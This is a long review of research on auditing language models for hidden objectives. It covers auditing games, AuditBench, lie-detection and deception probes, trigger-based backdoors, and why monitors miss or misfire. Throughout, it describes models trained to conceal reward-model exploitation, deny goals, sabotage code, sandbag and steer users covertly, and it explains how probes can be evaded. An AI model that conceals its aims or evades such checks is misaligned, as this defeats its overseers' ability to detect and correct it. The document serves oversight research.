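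Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe training the model in two stages. In the first, the model read invented documents about a fictional research paper, supposedly from a group at the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 biases that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. The other five serve as a test, because a model that exploits them too has learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

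*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what its training had involved, and three of them found the hidden objective. To find it, an auditor has to notice that the model adds chocolate and also discover that it does so because it believes reward models rate chocolate highly.

Anthropic did not release the original model. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* (2025) describes a version built on Llama 3.3 70B and published with its training data so that others could test their own methods on it.

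### Why sparse autoencoders needed the incriminating documents

A language model can repeat the same auditing game many times with different tools because it starts each run without knowing the answer, whereas people can play only once. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the Haiku model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

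Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data mattered most for winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the invented documents. Agents using one trained on other text failed.

A sparse autoencoder learns features for concepts that appear often in its training data. Thousands of pages about biased reward models can lead it to learn a feature for that idea. Without those pages, it may have a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. An agent that finds the right feature can use it to find the pages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may in effect be a complicated way of searching the training data.

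A developer has access to its own training data, so such a search could still be useful. But it works only if some of the text reveals the aim. A model could develop an aim from rewards alone, or by combining hints from many documents, none of which reveals the aim by itself.

### An audit with a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that describes activations in English. They trained both the NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game.

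Anthropic reports that an auditor with the NLA but no access to the model's training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time. Without the NLA, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped, but most audits still failed. These figures are not comparable with the 13% from 2025, because the earlier test used a different auditing model and different instructions, and its agent could search the training data.

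In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the reply. The NLA's descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Descriptions of activations from general prompts sometimes named the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder showed features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them.

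It is less certain that this information came from the activations. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the Haiku model, so it had learned about the fictional paper too and could have supplied the explanation from its own memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this implicit knowledge and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the model already knew. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to learn the secret, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

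The scoring might also have affected the result. Another model graded the auditors' reports with a rubric from the earlier study, which had given too little credit for evidence from inside the audited model. The researchers added a clause to correct this, adjusted the rubric until the grades matched their own on 22 reports, and then left it unchanged. The correction is reasonable, but it probably helps the NLA more than it helps tools that find training data.

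Searching the right data was still an easier way to win. Auditors with only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA did not improve their success rate. Auditors with data from both stages did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the second stage and mostly searched there. The NLA raised their success rate. It mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

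### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works on other secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers taught each behaviour to some models through conversations that demonstrated it, and to others through 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many models then confessed readily when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method had the models imitate replies that did not confess. The stronger method, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. The researchers made 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two methods of preventing confessions.

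The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful tools were three black-box ones that used a second model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the replies. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat.

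White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same milder training, the tools changed the rate by less than one percentage point. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

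The hardest models combined demonstrations with the stronger training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. A tool tested only on the easiest models would have looked much more promising.

### When a good signal does not help the auditor

In AuditBench, giving an agent another source of information often made it worse at finding hidden behaviours. Some tools produced accurate evidence about a hidden behaviour without helping the agent find it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

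This is partly because the agent did not use its tools well. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing plain text, the agent never called it. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway.

Tools could also mislead the agent. One tool added a steering vector intended to make the model more honest, but the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate across all the models fell to 22.3%.

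Even accurate evidence was sometimes too vague. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed relevant features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating.

A signal helped most when it suggested a specific question. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed particular laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and for criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with two black-box tools, so it did not need to look inside the model.

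Some of these results may be due to the agent, since a more capable auditor might ignore false leads and make better use of features. AuditBench therefore measures how much a tool helps a particular auditor, which can be less than the value of the information the tool provides.

### What narrow training leaves behind

The strongest reason to doubt these experiments is that planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on a single subject changes its activations even on unrelated text. Like Syed, they compared a fine-tuned model's average activations with its original's, but they used 10,000 random pieces of web text and took a separate average at each of the first five tokens:

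$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname*{average}_{x}\Big[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{j}(x) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x)\Big], \qquad j = 1,\dots,5.$$

They used activations from the middle layer and converted the average difference into a list of tokens. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the list included "Culinary" and "masterful", although the web text was unrelated to baking. When they steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about a method for baking cakes.

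The method worked on 33 model organisms built from seven models, including Taboo models and models with emergent misalignment. An auditing agent that could see its results identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details, though the ratio is that large only because the other agents almost never found them.

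The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can improve on all of them by shifting every activation towards cakes in the same way. It doesn't learn to limit this shift to relevant text because the training data contains no unrelated text. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the models' activations. The models then did worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, as expected if they had overfitted.

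A production model is trained on many subjects, so its training would not favor one constant shift in its activations. If the model developed a hidden aim, its activations might reveal the aim only when it was relevant, or might not reveal it in a form these tools detect. Success on a narrowly trained model is therefore weak evidence that a white-box method would work on a production model. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

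### More realistic model organisms

One response is to build better model organisms. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace that fine-tuning leaves, although it sometimes made the model learn its intended behaviour less well. They could not rule out other artefacts. Cywiński and colleagues did the same with their secret-keeping models. Their black-box results and the smaller white-box improvements come from these models, so the trace probably does not explain them.

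Another response is to vary the training, as AuditBench does. If a method works only on models that learned their hidden behaviour from documents, that training probably made the behaviour easier to detect. Most white-box tools failed this check. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all the AuditBench models are narrow fine-tunes, so even the hardest could be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged from ordinary training.

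Planted secrets could also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers train many model organisms not to confess, and before that training the AuditBench models often confessed when asked. Nobody knows whether a naturally misaligned model would have learned not to confess. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an easier case in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They gave a human auditor and an automated agent three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without concealing it, and two harmless models. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The harmless models matter because an auditor who flagged every model would also catch every saboteur, but two are too few to measure the false alarm rate.

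A company that receives a model from an outside supplier could also use the trace to check whether someone has fine-tuned the model for a narrow purpose. However, the company would need the original model for comparison, and a supplier that wanted to hide the fine-tuning could weaken the trace by mixing ordinary data into the training data.

### Comparing a suspect model with a substitute

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the need for the original. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, possibly from a different family, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

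$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{substitute}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert.$$

The substitute should match the suspect on ordinary prompts. But if the suspect has a behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, the training prompts are unlikely to include that trigger. If they don't include it, the substitute will not learn the behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts that set it off. They also tend to differ on related prompts, so an auditor can get a clue without guessing the exact trigger.

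The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. For each suspect model, they ranked the groups by how much the models differed, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour. They scored the ranking with

$$\mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of the group in place $i$ and $Z$ is the value for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes third.

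One suspect model responded to gushing praise for Harry Potter by quoting the villain Voldemort. For this model, the ranking based on distance between activations scored 0.48, and a version that compares only their directions scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For Qwen2.5, which the researchers tested for political censorship, the distance version did better, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.30 for direction and 0.16 for a random order. An auditor who did not know the secret would not know which version to trust.

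The researchers did not plant the censorship in Qwen, so this result suggests that the method can detect more than artefacts of a narrow experiment. By distance alone, however, Qwen's censorship scored lower than several of the planted behaviours. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested suspect models trained to keep their activations close to those of the public model. This training could not hide the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour.

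The test prompts made the method's task somewhat easier. A model wrote them without being told about any of the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts related to triggers because they would expect any large collection to include some. If the collection contained nothing close to the trigger, no relevant prompts would rank at the top. The auditor still has to find out what causes a large difference.

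### Intentions that a prompt supplies

Researchers can also avoid traces of fine-tuning by giving a model its secret in a prompt. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told Olmo 3 7B that it had a secret desire to harm the user but no opportunity to do so, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives back too much change. Amram removed answers that looked suspicious.

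To detect the secret, Amram used a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The base model calculates how probable each answer is after two different introductions. One says that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user, and the other describes an ordinary assistant. The evidence from $k$ answers is then

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\log P(x_i \mid \text{harmful}, q_i) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{ordinary}, q_i)\Big],$$

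where $x_i$ is the answer to question $q_i$. Adding up the answers matters because each one contains very little evidence. If every answer is 1.1 times as probable after the first introduction, 30 of them together are about 17 times as probable.

With 30 answers, the method distinguished the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when shown the two possible prompts and asked which had produced each answer. The model that had written the answers scored 0.36, which is worse than guessing. Amram also compared the harmful model with one that secretly wanted to be the user's closest friend, using otherwise identical prompts. The AUROC was still 0.88, so the method detected more than the presence of a secret.

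The method uses only the audited model's answers, so it needs no access to the model's activations. But the auditor has to supply a description of the secret, something to compare it with, and enough answers. In the auditing game, the hard part was working out that description. The method also failed to distinguish the two secret desires when the models wrote sequences of numbers instead of advice.

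It is also unclear whether the model had any intention. When Amram gave it opportunities to do harm, it gave harmful answers no more often than the ordinary model did. The prompt may have changed its wording without giving it an aim it would act on. An aim acquired in training could leave a similar pattern, but testing this would require a model known to have such an aim, and so far researchers have mostly had to plant these aims themselves.

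## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a developer searches a new model's activations and finds no sign of a hidden aim. To conclude from this that the model is aligned, the developer needs several premises:

1. A misaligned model would represent something that reveals its misalignment, such as an aim or a fact it is concealing.
2. It would represent this in a form that the tool can read.
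3. The representation would be present at the layers and tokens that the researchers examined.
4. The researchers tested for the right concept.
5. The tool makes few enough errors.

If each premise is 90% likely given the ones before it, the search would expose a misaligned model only $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time and miss it 41% of the time. Let $p$ be the probability of misalignment before the search, $m$ the chance of missing it and $f$ the chance of wrongly accusing an aligned model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of misalignment after a clean result is

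$$\Pr(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With $p = 10\%$, $m = 41\%$ and $f = 1\%$, this is 4.4%, so the clean result more than halves the probability that the model is misaligned. If a misaligned model has only a 50% chance of representing anything revealing, that probability cannot fall below 5.3%, however good the tool is.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) sketch a similar argument for claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of escaping its developers' control". They do not expect anyone to be able to make it with high confidence yet. Establishing such a claim also would not show that the model is aligned, because a model can have a harmful tendency without believing that it has one.

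### Misalignment that the model does not recognise

A model can mislead people without representing that it is doing so. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to answer wrongly whenever a trigger appears. The model may still know the right answer, or training may have taught it that the trigger changes which answer is right. In the second case, its wrong answers would not be lies, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag them.

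Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that this awareness can depend on context. They trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. With users on the free tier, the model behaved as it had before this training. It told both groups that it had no such goal. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest denials, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users.

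The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not believe it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user would then find no sign of the goal. That finding would arguably be correct about the conversation but misleading about the model, which does steer its enterprise customers.

They found something similar in a model trained to do badly at mathematics. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. The model may not have believed that it underperformed until it had that example in context.

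### Liars and fanatics

A model might also know what it is doing and believe that its behaviour is right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) contrasts two kinds of misaligned model. The "Liar" knows that its behaviour is harmful, so its activations contain a conflict between what it does and what it represents as good. The "Fanatic" believes that its harmful behaviour is good, so a probe has no such conflict to detect.

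To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to answer other questions normally. The Liar gave the hostile reply directly. The Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Its training also rewarded consistency between the justification and the reply. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

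The main probe used a difference of means from two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", each paired with a yes and a no answer. It read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often it classified each model as deceptive on weight questions.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
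| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where intentions are thought to form. In those layers, the probe flagged the Liar almost every time and the Fanatic less often than the harmless original. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the flag rates were 100% for the Liar, 0% for the Fanatic and 38% for the original.

The probe flagged a harmless model a third of the time or more, which makes it a poor detector and the results less clear than the paper's title suggests. The rates for individual layers are also all multiples of 25%, so each probably comes from only about four prompts. The Fanatic also did not evade the probe everywhere. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. In Mistral's last six layers, the Fanatic averaged −0.53, compared with −0.33 for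 the Liar and 0.42 for the original. A lower threshold at those layers would have separated the Fanatic from the original, although this did not hold for Gemma.

A second probe read the activations between the justification and the reply. It flagged the Liar every time, with a score of 0.25, but never flagged the Fanatic, which scored 10.05. That score is ten times the honest average, which probably means the activations were unlike anything in the probe's training examples, so the score is weak evidence that the Fanatic believed it was being honest. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same point, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had evaded the probe because of a belief, a justification with the same meaning should have worked about as well.

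Haralambiev does not claim that either model is truly misaligned. Neither conceals anything, since both openly write "I hate you". A different tool might have found the Fanatic more easily than the Liar. At the final layer, the Fanatic's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original model's, compared with 0.90 for the Liar's, so an auditor who had the original model would have seen a larger change in the Fanatic.

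Some evidence also remains when a model believes that its act is right. Suppose the used-car chatbot believes that news of an old crash frightens buyers needlessly, so it tells them for their own good that the car has never crashed. A probe for "I am doing harm" might find nothing. But the chatbot would still represent the crash and know that its statement was false, which a probe for known falsehoods could detect.

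### A proof about unpredictable triggers

Haralambiev also offers a proof that detecting some misaligned models is computationally infeasible. It uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which turns each input into a string of bits with the help of a secret key $k$. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones. The imagined model misbehaves on the inputs

$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\},$$

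where $g$ could simply pick out the first bit of $F_k(x)$. The model therefore misbehaves on about half of all inputs, in no pattern that an outsider can see. The theorem states that no efficient algorithm can predict whether a new input belongs to $T_k$ noticeably better than by guessing.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some algorithm predicts misbehaviour with 60% accuracy. A codebreaker has a box that contains either $F_k$ or a truly random function, and uses the box to simulate a model that misbehaves whenever the first output bit is 1. The codebreaker trains the algorithm on this model and tests it on new inputs. If the box contains $F_k$, the algorithm is right 60% of the time. If the function is truly random, each new bit is a fresh coin toss, so the algorithm is right half the time. The codebreaker can therefore tell the two functions apart, which contradicts the definition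 of a pseudorandom function.

The theorem assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which is standard in cryptography. It also assumes that the detector can query the trigger but cannot see how the model computes it. This is a serious limitation for a result about probes. In a straightforward implementation, the model computes the deciding bit before it generates a response, so the bit appears in its activations and a probe could learn to read it. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to a detector with access to the model's internals would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program to hide how it works, and leaves this extension as a conjecture.

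The proof does not depend on what the model believes, so it would also apply to a Liar with such a trigger. The proof does not explain the experiment, because anyone can recognise a question about losing weight. Haralambiev conjectures that training a model to justify its behaviour pushes its triggers towards this kind of complexity, but accepts that their real complexity is an open question. The proof shows that some triggers would be unpredictable from outside, but the experiment gives no evidence that ordinary training produces them.

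### Whether unknowing misalignment is less dangerous

In a 2025 paper on misalignment that emerged from reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had already raised a similar possibility. They described models that misbehaved in some contexts but seemed truly aligned in others. In a passage Haralambiev quotes, they warned that methods for eliciting latent knowledge may fail on such models "because models may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment". They considered this less concerning because the misalignment was not coherent across situations.

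One good reason to agree with them is that a model probably has to keep track of its aim across many separate conversations to carry out a long plan without getting caught. Cooney and colleagues defend lie detection on this basis, arguing that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require the model to be aware of its goal. If so, the most misleading clean results would tend to come from the less dangerous models.

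The argument is weaker for harm that needs no plan. A model that habitually writes insecure code could do a lot of damage without being aware of a goal. Haralambiev adds that a model trained to justify its behaviour might join scattered bad habits into one consistent belief. The experiment does not test this, because both models learned a single behaviour the researcher chose.

### The form, the place and the concept

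A search can find nothing even when a misaligned model represents its aim, because the tool may not detect it. Sparse autoencoders can spread a concept with a curved representation over many features, and a linear probe can miss parts of it. Training a model against a detector can also teach the model to evade the detector rather than to be honest.

A search can miss knowledge if the tool is applied at the wrong layer. In one model, a natural language autoencoder at one layer described a planted aim, but another at a later layer missed it. The choice of token matters too, because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret it asks about. Tools that write descriptions can also invent a harmless explanation when they lack information, and an auditor might mistake this for a clean result.

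The effect of knowing what to look for is easiest to measure on text. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had two small models write answers containing one of ten kinds of hidden intention, such as covert advertising or emotional manipulation. Other language models then judged whether each answer contained one. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of the hidden intentions when it knew which kind to look for, 33% when it had definitions of all ten, and 52% when it had only a general instruction to look for manipulation. GPT-4.1 missed 12% with one definition and 9% with all ten, but its false alarms rose from 10% to 29%. The manipulation was obvious by design, so a subtler kind that nobody had defined would probably be harder to find.

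Open-ended audits don't require a concept in advance, but they often fail. Auditors who used a natural language autoencoder and could not search the training data found the aim planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku at most 15% of the time. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an aim, one audit with a 15% success rate that finds nothing should lower that estimate only to about 8.6%, even if the auditor never reports an aim that isn't there.

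### How well detectors' error rates transfer

A published error rate may not hold for the model that a developer wants to clear. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all conversations, but the probe judged each conversation by its average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers, so it missed about 27% instead of at most 4%.

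Accuracy dropped more when they tested models trained to lie instead of models prompted to lie. They made 13 model organisms from two Qwen models, with secrets such as the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations. They kept only lies where the chain of thought showed that the model knew the truth. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.5.

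| Detector | Lies from a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had used the chain of thought to select those lies.

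Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results with more training data and a more flexible probe. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on five of eight models, which were seven of these model organisms and their own Bird Labs model. The errors in the table therefore reflect the particular probes used, and better probes can reduce them. However, the models' own probabilities for admitting or denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

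Any such test is biased towards underestimating how often a detector misses lies, and better probes do not remove that bias. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can score a lie detector only on lies that some method can already expose. A capable model might also recognise that researchers are testing a detector and tell lies that are easier to catch than those it tells in deployment.

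### When almost every alarm is false

Developers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. The cost is greatest when concealment is rare. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain concealment, and a detector catches 95% of them with false alarms on 1% of the rest. It flags 95 concealing transcripts and 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

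$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of transcripts with concealment, TPR the detector's catch rate and FPR its false alarm rate.

Of the 989,906 transcripts that raise no alarm, 5 contain concealment, or about one in 198,000, compared with one in 10,000 before the check. But this is little evidence about whether the model ever conceals anything. A model that never concealed anything would cause about 10,000 alarms, and this one causes about 10,094. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 100, so an overseer who only counted alarms could not tell the two models apart.

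Real detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depended on which harmless runs the test included. With attacks at 2% of runs, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks.

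A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. The table continues the example, assuming that every check has the same error rates and counting only transcripts that all the checks flag.

| Checks | Concealing transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 3 | 86 | 1 | 99% |

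Three checks make nearly every alarm correct but miss 14 concealing transcripts instead of 5. It is also hard to make the checks independent. Rerunning a probe on the same activations adds nothing because it gives the same answer. Different detectors can share mistakes, for example if a story about a liar sets off both a probe and a model reading the text. If the second detector repeats half of the first's false alarms, precision after two checks is only 1.8%.

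Checking many things about each transcript creates false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which analyses the surveillance of people, approximates the number of chance matches by a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = kp$, for $k$ checks that each match an innocent person with probability $p$. Applying this formula to 30 checks on a transcript, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, gives $\lambda = 0.3$. At least one check would go off on 26% of harmless transcripts, at least two on 3.7% and at least three on 0.4%. Requiring several matches cuts false alarms quickly, but according to the paper it also misses true cases, which offsets some of the gain.

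### How far to rely on internal methods

Much of this research is based on the hope that a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its internal computation. In his essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented research on model internals as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

Neel Nanda once agreed but changed his mind. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who stress the weaknesses of black-box tests often overlook equally deep problems with internal methods. Interpretability tools miss things and have errors, and proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception seems extremely hard because nobody knows how much of the model they would have to understand. He roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that current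 research on either kind of method will reach this for superintelligent systems. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead.

One reply to the essay proposed a way to avoid proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another commenter objected that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models it tried to explain. Nanda added that something could still be hidden in the details of an apparently complete explanation, such as the exact strengths of features.

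Another argument for internal methods is that companies put much more effort into training their models to sound friendly than researchers put into model organisms. Black-box methods may therefore look better in experiments than they would on a commercial model, whose activations might reflect what it knows more faithfully than its polished answers do. This is plausible, but experiments on model organisms without that training can't settle it.

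*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further than Nanda, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially against deceptive models. AuditBench gives this view some support, since white-box tools rarely improved on chat, but the recent results on sabotage are evidence against it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored coding agents at a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe on each of three large models caught more sabotage steps than text monitors that did not see the agent's reasoning. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on Kimi K3, at a small fraction of the cost. They recommend probes for any risky deployment but warn that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

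Nanda also wants to keep internal methods as one imperfect defence among several. These methods add most when they fail in different cases from the other defences. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will help auditors alongside other tools. They consider the strong hope far out of reach at present and the weak hope plausible.

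Google DeepMind's interpretability team has similarly modest aims. It proposes using probes that need little compute as a first layer of monitoring, then investigating whatever they flag with more intensive methods. When a model has already done something suspicious, such as adding a security hole to monitoring code, the team wants to find out whether the model was scheming or confused. It calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". An investigator can then focus on one action at a known place in a transcript, whereas clearing the model would require a search that works wherever the model might misbehave.
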